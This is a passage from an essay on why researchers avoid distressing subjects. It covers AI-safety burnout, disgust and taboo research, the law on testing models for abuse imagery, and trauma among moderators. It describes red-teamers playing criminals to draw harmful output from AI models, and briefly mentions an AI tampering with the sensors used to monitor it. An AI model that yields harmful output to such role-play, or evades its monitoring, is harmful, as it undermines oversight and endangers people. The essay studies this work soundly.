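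Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the podcast, also talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. The therapists described a permanent low-level emergency in which people compulsively check the news and social media. These frightened people read more about the danger, which is the opposite of information avoidance. Greenberg doubts the reading helps them much, because he thinks that at least 97% of the time a news story only reminds them of a danger they already knew about.

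News reports from 2026 describe more serious cases. Several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute took leave because of mental health difficulties, according to a Financial Times story that Lee (2026) summarised in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, someone who spent the summer at Constellation, a workplace that many AI safety organisations share, recalls seeing "a fair amount of burnout". Neither account gives a rate to compare with other workplaces. Some of the institute's staff may have been distressed by the material they work with rather than by what they expect AI to do.

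The most famous resignation of the year was Jacob Coxon's. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that he announced in September 2026 that he had left Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. He told the BBC that those still at Anthropic were frightened too, according to The News International (2026). Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that a colleague who had stayed agreed with him.

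If Coxon is right about his former colleagues, many of them are afraid of what they are building but keep building it. Their fear may affect them in other ways, but it hasn't made them leave. Coxon did leave, but his job was making models more capable, so safety research didn't lose anyone. He also didn't avoid the subject, and one of his posts about it reached 24 million views. He might have resigned without feeling any fear, because anyone who believes their work could end humanity has a good reason to stop.

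### Hard problems and horrible problems

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has accused the field of a different kind of avoidance. In December 2024 he wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, pick problems because they are easy and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth largely takes this claim as given, linking to earlier posts for the argument, and focuses on why it happens.

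His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when the instruments people rely on give false readings. After a few months she realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, even though nobody in the story is afraid.

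Wentworth adds a second explanation, which he calls flinching away. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so people couldn't detect some problems. She wonders whether anyone could solve this without trusting the sensors, but she can't see where to start, and within seconds she goes back to something easier. Afterwards she comes up with reasons for her choice, such as that the easier work will help with near-term AI systems. Wentworth thinks that if someone argued her out of one reason, she would quickly find another.

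Carol turns away because she has no idea what to do next, not because she is thinking about people dying, though her reaction sounds like fear. Wentworth's remedy fits that reading. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc, because they can see how to start on the hard problems. Those skills wouldn't help someone who avoided the problems because they couldn't bear to think about extinction.

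The essay drew a lot of criticism. In the discussion below it, Leo Gao accused Wentworth of a "nirvana fallacy", or rejecting real progress because it falls short of an ideal. Many language researchers once wrongly dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that avoided the real problem of intelligence. Gao also pointed out that most work in any field is poor, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth agreed, but replied that in alignment the poor work also spreads best. He conceded that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

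Other critics defended the choice of easier problems. A later reviewer of the essay wrote that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, and objected to his "armchair psychologizing" about people who disagree with him. Another commenter argued that it is sensible to be wary of abstract theory because it gives researchers few signs of whether they are making progress.

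One reply comes close to an emotional explanation. It concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered the theoretical work that Wentworth admires and later more or less declared defeat. The commenter argued that MIRI's extreme pessimism "deflates motivation" and leads people to think that if MIRI is right they are doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it is wrong. This is close to what Witte's model predicts for people who are frightened and feel helpless. But people can also make the same assumption by calm calculation, since work makes no difference in a world that is certain to end. Rodriguez told Greenberg that she reasons this way. She feels sad about the possible worlds in which nothing could have helped, and acts as if she lives in one where her work matters.

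Wentworth's characters are invented, and he offers no data on how often real researchers flinch or why. But aversion to difficulty and aversion to horror should lead researchers to avoid different work. Researchers put off by difficulty would avoid very hard questions even on harmless subjects, as they presumably do in pure mathematics, while those put off by horror would avoid even easy work on terrible subjects. The specialists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey gave one of their highest scores to tests of whether AI models can help people make weapons of mass destruction. They thought progress was possible and recommended the work despite its horrible subject, though recommending such work to other people is easier than doing it.

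### The people who join and the people who leave

Fear also brings people into the field, as it may have done with Bengio. In Greenberg's survey, some respondents said that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that a question about the work's toll on their mental health had no option for saying it had helped. One reason may be that working on the problem makes people feel less helpless. If so, people who worry about AI and do nothing about it may be more distressed than those who work on it every day.

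However, fear's influence is easy to overestimate. Rodriguez remembers a "high" when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, and found the ideas as absorbing as good science fiction. Greenberg thinks people are drawn to the feeling of having special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world. Someone who joined the field for the excitement could easily say later that they joined out of fear.

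Most of this testimony comes from people who stayed. Suppose that 100 people start working on AI risk and 50 of them find it very distressing. Within a year, 30 of those 50 leave, along with 10 of the others. A survey of the remaining 60 would find that 20 of them, or a third, were distressed. That figure would understate how common distress had been at the start, and the survey would not show that distressed people were three times as likely to leave.

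Greenberg's survey probably underrepresents people who avoid the subject out of fear, although it may overrepresent people with psychological difficulties, since they have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about them. The 45% who had considered cutting back or leaving were still in the field when they answered, so the figure doesn't measure how many people leave. Measuring that would require assessing the fears of everyone who starts an introductory course on AI safety and tracking them for several years, including those who drop out. Even that would miss people who are put off before they start a course, such as a student who reads one article about extinction, feels sick and chooses another field.

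## Disgust, taboo and subjects that are forbidden to study

A student who feels sick after reading about an AI risk may be disgusted rather than afraid. Fear usually fades once the danger has gone, but disgust can persist. In a 1980s experiment, Paul Rozin and colleagues found that people were reluctant to drink juice that a dead, sterilised cockroach had touched, although they knew the juice was safe. If research subjects can disgust people in the same way, making the work safe may not be enough to attract researchers.

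### How disgust spreads

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) lists the usual causes of disgust, including bodily waste, decay, rats, insects and certain sexual acts. According to one theory, disgust grew out of the reflex to spit out bitter food, which might be poisonous. According to another, it evolved to protect people from disease.

In the disease theory, thinking of something disgusting is enough to cause disgust. Acts that carry no risk of infection can also become disgusting because they remind people of something else. So a subject could disgust a researcher who works only with spreadsheets.

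Colleagues might also associate the researcher with the subject. Supporters of the bitter-food theory think disgust later extended to people who do immoral things. Someone who studies such people might seem tainted too, despite having done nothing wrong. This is only a guess, because the research that Landy and Goodwin review concerns offences and offenders, not the people who study them.

A researcher disgusted by a subject would avoid it even in private, while one who feared other people's disgust might be happy to study it if nobody found out. Recording only who avoids the subject doesn't show which reason they had.

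### Disgust and moral judgement

Many psychologists have claimed that disgust makes people's moral judgements harsher. In an early experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised volunteers to feel disgust when they read an ordinary word, such as "often". The volunteers condemned wrongdoing more strongly when its description contained that word. Other psychologists got similar results with a foul-smelling spray or a filthy desk.

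Landy and Goodwin gathered 51 studies of this kind, 20 of them unpublished, with a total of 5,102 participants. On average, disgust made moral judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, so the average disgusted participant was harsher than about 54% of the comparison group. The average effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that positive results were more likely to be published. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published figure for studies that seemed to be missing, it fell to −0.01.

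Even the small effect may not come from disgust in particular. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, asked some participants to put a hand in imitation vomit and others in ice water. The people with cold hands judged offences most severely. A second experiment gave the theory more support, since the imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences.

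All these experiments concern incidental disgust, which is disgust unrelated to what people are judging. They give little reason to think that a bad smell in the office would make a reviewer reject more papers. But a researcher who avoids a revolting subject is reacting to the subject itself, and the experiments were designed to exclude that kind of disgust.

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, which would account for only about 5% of the differences in how harshly people judge. Disgust may also not be the cause. Landy and Goodwin point out that strict people may pay more attention to other people's poor hygiene, and so feel disgusted more often.

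Disgust also doesn't always decide what people think is right. In one experiment that Landy and Goodwin describe, volunteers considered a dilemma in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Their answers depended mainly on which choice they thought would do the least harm, not on how disgusted they felt. Similarly, a scientist could find a subject revolting and believe that somebody should study it, but not want to study it themselves.

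Researchers' own descriptions of their feelings may not show whether they feel disgust. Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, notes that psychologists still disagree about whether immoral acts cause physical disgust or people just use the word. A researcher who calls a subject "disgusting" may only mean that it makes them angry.

### Taboo trade-offs

People can also disapprove of a thought even if nobody acts on it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "sacred value" for something a community treats as infinitely important, such as a child's life. A taboo trade-off weighs a sacred value against an ordinary one, usually money.

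For *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues recruited 127 students from political groups that ranged from libertarian to Marxist and asked them whether people should be free to buy and sell various things. Trade in votes, body organs and adoption rights hardly bothered the libertarians, but the average outrage across all the students was 4.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.68 for ordinary purchases such as a house.

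Tetlock and colleagues also asked the students to help a campaign against the sale of adoption rights. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing if they had just been thinking about forbidden trades (about 5.6 out of 7) than if the request came first (about 4.4). Tetlock and colleagues explain this as "moral cleansing", in which even a brief thought about breaking a taboo makes people feel contaminated, so they act to reaffirm their values. But they concede that the list of trades may simply have alerted the students to a political threat.

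In a second experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital director called Robert. He could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other things the hospital needed. The participants' average outrage depended on what he chose and how long he took:

| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the boy | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

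In the top row, Robert did what most people wanted, but participants thought much less of him if he had hesitated. It would be too strong to say they condemned him, because 3.43 is below the middle of the scale. Other participants read a version in which Robert had one liver for two dying boys. Their average outrage was 4.37 when he decided quickly and 3.18 when he thought for a long time. So participants objected to the idea that he might let a child die to save money, not to careful thought itself.

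Two further experiments, which were closer to scientific work, looked at the use of statistics about race that might improve a prediction but that many people find offensive to use. Participants committed to racial equality were the least likely to use the statistics and the angriest at those who did. Some of these participants used the statistics without realising it, and afterwards tried to show that they were fair-minded.

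These results suggest that studying a forbidden subject could damage a scientist's reputation, because it means thinking about the subject for years, and outsiders may take that as a sign of bad character. But describing the research differently can change the reaction. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. A scientist could truthfully describe the same project as "finding out whether a model will produce abuse images" or as "protecting children from abuse images", and reviewers might well prefer the second.

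Distaste for a practice can restrict people who don't share it. In his 2007 paper *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, the economist Alvin Roth argued that distaste can limit a market as effectively as technology does. Most countries allow people to give away a kidney but not to sell one, even when both buyer and seller are willing. Much of the opposition comes from people who would have no part in the sale. Research may be open to similar interference, because outsiders who find a project disgusting can persuade politicians to stop it even when the scientist and funder are content with it.

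### What scientists avoid

The sociologist Joanna Kempner and two colleagues interviewed 41 American academics in 2002 and 2003 about subjects that are forbidden to study. They published the first results in *Science* in 2005 and a fuller account in *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011). Most of the interviewees were sociologists, microbiologists or specialists in drugs and alcohol, and only one was a computer scientist. According to CBS News, half felt constrained by formal rules, and even more by unwritten ones.

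These researchers strongly favoured open inquiry in principle. Thirty-seven of the 41 disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results clashed with social norms. But 39% said they or their colleagues had held back research that went against the dogmas of their discipline.

The researchers had learned where the limits were mainly from stories about colleagues who got into trouble. One drug researcher knew someone who left the field after losing state funding for a study of controlled drinking. Another believed that paying cocaine addicts to stay clean worked very well, but he decided not to study it because he imagined how it would look on the front page of the local paper. A microbiologist avoided experiments on primates because he wanted to "lunatic-proof" his life against violent animal rights activists. These people feared publicity, losing funding or being attacked,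 and none of them described being revolted by the work.

But the interviews can't rule out disgust. Kempner and colleagues chose successful academics, who had probably settled long before on subjects they could tolerate. Interviewees may also find it easier to blame an intolerant public than to admit to being squeamish.

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) reports a survey of scientists after a political attack. In 2003, a list of more than 150 researchers, most of whom had federal grants to study sexual behaviour or drug use, circulated in Congress. The National Institutes of Health defended every grant and nobody lost funding. Even so, half of the 82 scientists who answered the survey had removed potentially controversial words from later grant applications, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. The subjects they avoided included childhood sexual abuse.

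The researchers had all chosen to study sensitive subjects before the attack, so their own disgust is unlikely to be why some gave those subjects up. The politicians' disgust could have been an indirect cause. However, about 10% said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the research.

One researcher told Kempner, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Someone who searched grant titles for "sex workers" would miss this work, and might conclude that scientists were avoiding the subject when they had only renamed it.

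For the largest of these surveys, *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues invited 4,603 professors at 133 universities in late 2021, and 470 took part. The survey presented ten taboo claims, mostly about race, sex and gender, that other psychologists had suggested in 41 interviews. The professors rated, from 0 to 100, how reluctant they would be to share their views on each claim in a professional setting. Average reluctance ranged from 26, for the claim that demographic diversity often makes workplaces perform worse, to 50, for the claim that sexual coercion by men probably evolved because it gave men an advantage.

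Clark and colleagues found that the professors' biggest worries about speaking openly were attacks on social media (64 out of 100) and ostracism by their peers (55). They worried much less about losing their jobs (18). Professors with tenure, who are very hard to dismiss, were as reluctant to speak as those without it. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because tenure doesn't protect professors from what they fear most.

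The psychologists' fear has some basis. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* describes a national survey in which 4–11% of American academics reported being disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. But the psychologists' own average support for discouraging research was at most 23 out of 100 for each of the ten claims, and most felt contempt for colleagues who campaign to retract papers on moral grounds. Perhaps a small minority frightens everyone else, or psychologists who favour suppression were less likely to take part.

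The professors were most reluctant to talk about sexual coercion, which is arguably the most repugnant subject on the list. Disgust could explain this, but they may also have worried that colleagues would think they were excusing rape. The survey didn't ask about disgust, and it measured the professors' willingness to speak rather than what they chose to study.

Moral offence might also affect funding by making research look worse than it is. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, about 100 participants rated morally offensive studies 0.36 standard deviations less plausible than neutral ones and 0.22 standard deviations less deserving of funding. The participants had no grants to give out, and offence isn't the same as disgust. But if grant reviewers react the same way, they could turn down an offensive project while believing they had judged it on its quality.

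### Testing AI models for abuse material

The clearest AI example of a forbidden subject is testing whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for such material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

When red-teamers test whether a model can generate child sexual abuse images, a successful test creates an illegal image. British law makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute such images, including those made with AI. Deleting the image immediately wouldn't undo the harm. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt point out in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that this material does harm as soon as it exists, whereas other kinds of synthetic content do harm only when someone shares them.

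Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has studied the legal risks in the United States. She explains in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the US Constitution protects some, but not all, AI-generated abuse material as free speech. A tester can't be sure in advance which kind a model will produce.

Pfefferkorn returned to the subject in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that the law doesn't adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users, and that this "frightens companies". She and her Stanford colleagues propose a "safe harbor", or legal protection for companies that test their models responsibly, which Tech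 Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes.

Independent researchers face other obstacles. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that AI companies' usage policies generally forbid attempts to draw out many kinds of undesirable output, even legal ones. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that researchers who publish a model could face criminal charges over abuse images that other people make with it. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that a lack of datasets and benchmarks can keep academics from doing some work on harmful content and malicious use.

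In November 2025, the British government proposed amending the law to let "authorised testers" from technology companies and child protection charities check whether AI systems can produce abuse images. According to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), criminal liability had until then prevented developers from running these tests.

The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, but testers still need permission. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the new "Technology Testing Defence" lets a minister permit relevant organisations to possess AI tools designed to create abuse images, for purposes such as testing. The permission doesn't oblige anyone to test, and Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes a call for the government to make testing compulsory for developers.

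The same law creates a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying such tools, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders, not AI developers. In late August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* listed the offence as not yet in force. The Act includes a defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime. A safety researcher might be able to use this defence, but would have to prove it in court. It applies only to the new offence, not to the older ones of making or possessing images.

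### Is the barrier law or disgust?

The law alone could explain the lack of testing, even if disgust had no effect. Pfefferkorn compares the problem to computer security, where the US Justice Department did not begin to protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith until 2022, according to Newser. Those researchers needed protection even though few people find software flaws disgusting.

Public disgust may have helped bring about the law, but abuse images are also illegal for good reasons that don't depend on disgust. Offenders often use AI to make images of real children, and some use the images for blackmail.

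Britain's change in the law is a partial test of whether the law or disgust was the main barrier to testing. If it was the law, organisations should start testing soon after they get permission, while those in countries without such protection should not. If well-paid testing jobs then stayed empty while similar jobs on other risks were filled, disgust would be a more likely explanation. Compulsory testing would be less informative, since companies would have to do it however their staff felt.

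Even a rapid increase in testing wouldn't prove that the law had been the only barrier, because official permission also protects testers' reputations by showing colleagues that the work is respectable.

Another approach would be to look at research on the same subject that is already legal. Researchers can study how companies report abuse material, or what support victims need, without creating or seeing any images. If they avoid these topics too, criminal law is probably not the main reason, although poor career prospects might be.

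An experiment could separate the explanations more directly by sending AI researchers job offers that differ only in the subject, the legal protection and whether their names will become public. Researchers worried about prosecution should accept once they have legal protection, and those worried about their reputations should accept if they can stay anonymous. Disgusted researchers should refuse even with both. Others might refuse because published results could help offenders, or because they expect the images to distress them, so the experiment would also have to ask people for their reasons.

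## What disturbing material does to the people who study it

A researcher who tests AI models for abuse images may have to look at the images, even with full legal protection. Psychologists have studied the distress this kind of exposure causes, mainly among nurses, social workers and police officers, and more recently among academics and content moderators, who decide which posts a website should remove. They have found plenty of evidence that the work hurts some people, but much less evidence about whether it makes them give up the subject.

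### Secondary traumatic stress and the ProQOL scale

Secondary traumatic stress resembles post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but it affects people who have only seen, heard or read about someone else's trauma. In *The Positive and Negative Impacts of Researching Emotionally Challenging Topics*, Brance, Skinner and colleagues (2026) describe four groups of symptoms. Distressing memories keep coming back. The person avoids thoughts and reminders of the trauma. They are constantly on edge, startle easily and sleep badly. Their mood and beliefs change for the worse, so they may withdraw from other people or think badly of themselves.

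Avoidance is the symptom most likely to affect what researchers study. Someone who can't bear reminders of child abuse will find it hard to keep reading interviews with abused children. If many researchers had the full condition, we should expect some of them to move to other subjects.

Psychologists also use the terms "vicarious trauma", which usually means a lasting change in someone's beliefs after long exposure, and "burnout", which is exhaustion from prolonged stress of any kind. Short contracts can cause burnout as easily as horrifying data can. The terms overlap, and Brance and colleagues point out that studies of researchers often don't say how severe the symptoms were or how long they lasted, so "secondary trauma" in the literature can refer to either three nights of bad dreams or a disabling illness.

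A common way to measure these effects is the Professional Quality of Life scale, or ProQOL. It has 30 statements, ten each on secondary traumatic stress, burnout and "compassion satisfaction", the fulfilment people get from helping others. People rate how often each statement has been true of them in the past 30 days, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Adding up each set of ten gives three scores between 10 and 50. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) treats 22 or less as low, 23 to 41 as average and 42 or more as high. Someone who answered "rarely" to all ten statements about secondary traumatic stress would score 20, which is low. The scale is a screening tool, so even a high score isn't a diagnosis.

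Bennett, Di Cara and Winstone (2025), in *Understanding and supporting the mental health and professional quality of life*, reworded the scale for researchers and used it in an online survey of 254 academics who study mental health in the UK. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress was 19.1, which is low, but the highest was 42, which is high. Their average burnout score was 24.6, which is moderate.

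More worryingly, Bennett and colleagues note that the scores match those of psychologists in New Zealand during the Covid-19 pandemic and exceed those of Italian hospital staff at its peak in 2020. The comparison may be right, but people who are struggling have more reason to answer a survey about mental health. About two thirds of the respondents had experienced a mental health condition, and 18% of those said their work had contributed to it.

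In the survey, researchers who used qualitative methods, such as interviews, scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher for secondary traumatic stress (between three and four points on the original scale) than those who worked only with numbers. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 35 respondents worked purely with numbers. But a gap is plausible, since a statistician can study suicide for years without reading a suicide note. Researchers could therefore reduce their distress without changing the subject they study, by switching from interviews to datasets. A count of papers on suicide would not show this switch, although the field would be learning less about what suicidal people think.

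### Do researchers give up subjects that distress them?

A quarter of Bennett and colleagues' respondents had used drugs or alcohol to cope with feelings about their work, and 21% had taken sick leave. The team didn't measure whether anyone had narrowed or changed their subject, and they surveyed only people who still worked in mental health research. Junior researchers were no more distressed than senior ones, though the team had predicted they would be. One explanation the team mentions is that people who burn out early in their careers leave the field.

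In a more directly relevant study, Brance and colleagues interviewed 31 University of Bath staff in 2023 who researched subjects such as violence, abuse, conflict and discrimination. On average, they had been doing sensitive research for 12 years. They described sadness, guilt, fear and disgust, and one remembered "a physical repulsion" and feeling sick while collecting data. One participant's husband temporarily moved out so he wouldn't have to hear the recordings she was transcribing.

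Several interviewees described what Brance and colleagues call "creating distance from research material". One would break off from analysing interviews to do a hobby, then feel too guilty to enjoy it. Others took a break after a harrowing interview, or went for a walk to separate the material from the rest of the day. Brance and colleagues think this often looked more like avoidance than a planned way of coping. But the distance seems to have been brief. In their examples under this heading, people stepped back from the data or from fieldwork, and none moved to a gentler subject.

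The person with the hobby had spent two years applying for jobs outside academia, partly because the research gave them "dark thoughts in the middle of the night", and was writing another application at the time of the interview. They also found the work "dry and burdensome", a common complaint about many jobs. Brance and colleagues mention "the decision of some researchers to shift careers" in their discussion, but the only such case in their results is this person, who hadn't yet left.

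Nearly all the interviewees felt angry about what had happened to the people they studied, and they generally thought the anger was good for their work. One said it was probably the reason they did research at all. Another felt "fueled" by it. A third called it "absolutely necessary" but warned it could turn into despair or cynicism. Many also said they loved their subject, found it fascinating or felt privileged that people trusted them with their stories.

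Material that distresses researchers can also keep them working on it. Brance and colleagues left the positive effects out of their early presentations and first draft, and went back to the interviews only after audience members and a reviewer objected. Other researchers who set out to document harm may have left out positive effects without anyone noticing.

Anger probably draws researchers to some AI risks more than others. It needs a victim and someone to blame. Child abuse images and biased hiring systems involve both, but a future loss of control over AI has no victims yet. If anger affects AI researchers as it seems to affect the Bath interviewees, it should draw them towards harms that are already happening. This is only a guess, since the interviewees studied people rather than machines.

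Extremism researchers see some of the worst material that any academics study. Pearson, Whittaker and colleagues interviewed 39 of them in Europe and North America for the REASSURE project's report, *Online Extremism and Terrorism Researchers' Security, Safety, and Resilience*. About half had watched at least one execution video. One woman in her twenties had watched around 1,000 by the Islamic State group, often pausing and rewinding to transcribe them. A man in his forties had kept such images apart from the rest of his life for most of his career, but when he was walking on a beach with his daughters, the surf reminded him of a beheading video.

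Even so, 12 of the 39 researchers reported no harm. One had studied jihadist material for almost twenty years and said he had got used to it, as an ambulance driver does. The other 27 reported some harm, but not all of it came from the material. Nine of the 39 had received death threats, and harassment was common among the women who studied the far right. A researcher who gave up the subject after a death threat would be responding to danger rather than to distress caused by the material.

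The most gruesome material wasn't always the hardest to bear. One doctoral student could prepare himself for an execution video because he knew what was coming, but hours of far-right videos wore him down and left him apathetic about life. If that is typical, an AI researcher might find months of reading moderately hateful chatbot replies harder than looking at a few appalling images.

Twelve of the 13 interviewees with five years' experience or less had suffered harm that affected them. Half of the ten with at least ten years' experience had suffered no significant harm. People may get used to the work, or those who can't stand it may leave. The newcomers were also unlucky, because about half of them were studying jihadist groups when the Islamic State's violence was at its height.

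Pearson and colleagues' interviewees valued being able to choose what they watched. One said she "could drop all of this tomorrow" without any serious effect on her job. Such freedom may protect researchers, but it also makes a subject easy to abandon. Almost all the interviewees thought the research was worth doing despite its effects on them. Some withdrew from social media and public appearances to avoid abuse, and withdrawing can damage a junior researcher's career. Threats may therefore make research on extremism less visible even if people continue to do it.

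The evidence on child maltreatment is broader but less direct. Valjee, Collings and Rowlett (2025), in *Research-Induced Distress Among Qualitative Researchers Who Engage in Research on Child Maltreatment*, reviewed 30 studies covering 156 researchers. They looked at what researchers thought made distress more or less likely and didn't count how many people left. Twenty of the studies mentioned child sexual abuse as a risk factor, 18 trauma in the researcher's own past, and 15 working alone. The most common protective factor was regular discussion with the rest of the team, mentioned in 19 studies.

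One researcher in the review began having panic attacks soon after starting to collect data and couldn't continue recruiting participants. The researcher later developed flashbacks and recognised them as memories of being sexually abused as a child. The material interrupted this research, but partly because of the researcher's own history. Another researcher admitted being reluctant to talk to anyone about the distress, for fear of being criticised for choosing such a topic.

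Valjee and colleagues also quote earlier estimates of how common distress is among social researchers. One study put it at 57.7%, while another found symptoms of traumatic stress in only 9.1%. The estimates depend heavily on how distress is defined. More than half of a field may find its work upsetting at times, but far fewer are likely to have symptoms that would force them to stop.

In a smaller British study, *Improving Emotional Safety, Coping, and Resilience Among Women Conducting Research*, Kaul, Chavendera and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven women who study sexual and domestic violence. All seven had experienced symptoms of secondary trauma. Some had wondered whether they were in the right job, and one had taken a career break and felt ashamed of needing it.

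Together, these studies report one person applying for other jobs, one career break and one person who couldn't continue recruiting. These cases don't show how often people leave, because the researchers, like Greenberg, mostly studied people who were still doing the work. A funder could get a better answer from its own records. It could compare everyone who received a first grant to study child abuse with everyone who received a similar grant to study, say, how children learn to read, and see what share of each group applied to study the same subject again.

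### Content moderators

Moderators usually see more disturbing material than academics and have less choice about it. They are also easier to count because their employers know who they are.

For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry, an unusually high response rate for this kind of research. They used the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress in the past week, scored from 0 to 40. The moderators averaged 10.7, compared with 4.7 in a study of the general population. About 24% had moderate or severe distress, and 34% scored at least 13, a level associated with clinical depression.

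Those figures are lower than in the same researchers' earlier survey, in which 35% of moderators had moderate or severe distress and 48% scored 13 or more. That survey was anonymous and online, its response rate is unknown, and distressed moderators may have been more likely to answer. The company in the newer study may also be a better employer than most, or its material may be milder. Only half of its moderators saw content they found distressing at least once a week.

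Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, meaning that more exposure goes with more harm. But their results look more like a threshold, because people who saw such content weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who saw it less often or never. If so, an employer would do more good by ensuring that nobody sees the material every day than by slightly reducing everyone's exposure.

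Depression could also lead moderators to report more exposure, because the survey asked how often they saw content that they personally found distressing, and a person who is already depressed may find more things distressing. Of the 46 moderators with daily exposure, 16 still had healthy or low scores. Half of those who had moved to moderation from customer support said that their wellbeing had improved. The researchers didn't expect this, and suggest that the company's special support for moderators might explain it.

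Savio and colleagues followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs whose main job was to review highly graphic material. All of them had access to the company's resilience training. Their average ProQOL score for secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 when they were new and 21.2 about a year later, slightly higher than the British mental health researchers' 19.1. Their burnout score was around 18, much lower than the researchers' 24.6.

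The two groups were selected and surveyed differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the academics have the harder job. TaskUs screens applicants for psychological traits that predict how well they will cope, and its moderators were answering questions from their own employer, although the company's research team promised confidentiality. The academics had volunteered for a survey about mental health. Still, the comparison suggests that disturbing material isn't the main cause of burnout among researchers. Insecure contracts and heavy workloads may matter more, and those could drive people out of any subject.

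Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed a survey at the last stage. Savio and colleagues can't tell how many of the others had left the company, ignored the survey or joined too recently to take it. Based on the published averages, the 131 had started with an average secondary stress score of 20.2, and the rest with about 21.8. This small difference could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if the more distressed moderators were more likely to leave.

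### Acting the part of the wrongdoer

Red-teamers see much of the same material as content moderators, but they also have to think of something terrible and then get a model to produce it.

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, describe how red-teamers test AI systems. The tester plays a character such as a sex trafficker, a terrorist or a racist, and may first have to study how such people talk. The tester then invents a way this person might try to get the system's help, reads what the system produces and judges how harmful it is. Sometimes the character is innocent, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. In either case, the tester succeeds by getting a bad result, and one red-teamer suggested "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto for the profession.

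Red-teaming could cause what psychologists call moral injury, the guilt or shame people feel when they have violated their own moral code or failed to prevent a violation. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who do content work for AI companies, including red-teamers, offers some first-hand evidence. *When Testing AI Tests Us* draws on it to report that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. Moderators may also feel sickened by what they see, but their job doesn't require skill at producing it.

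On the other hand, it isn't obvious that playing a wrongdoer is worse than seeing what real wrongdoers have done. A red-teamer who asks a chatbot to plan a kidnapping knows that nobody has been kidnapped, a comfort that a moderator watching a video of real abuse doesn't have. Red-teamers can also treat the work as a game, and some clearly enjoy it.

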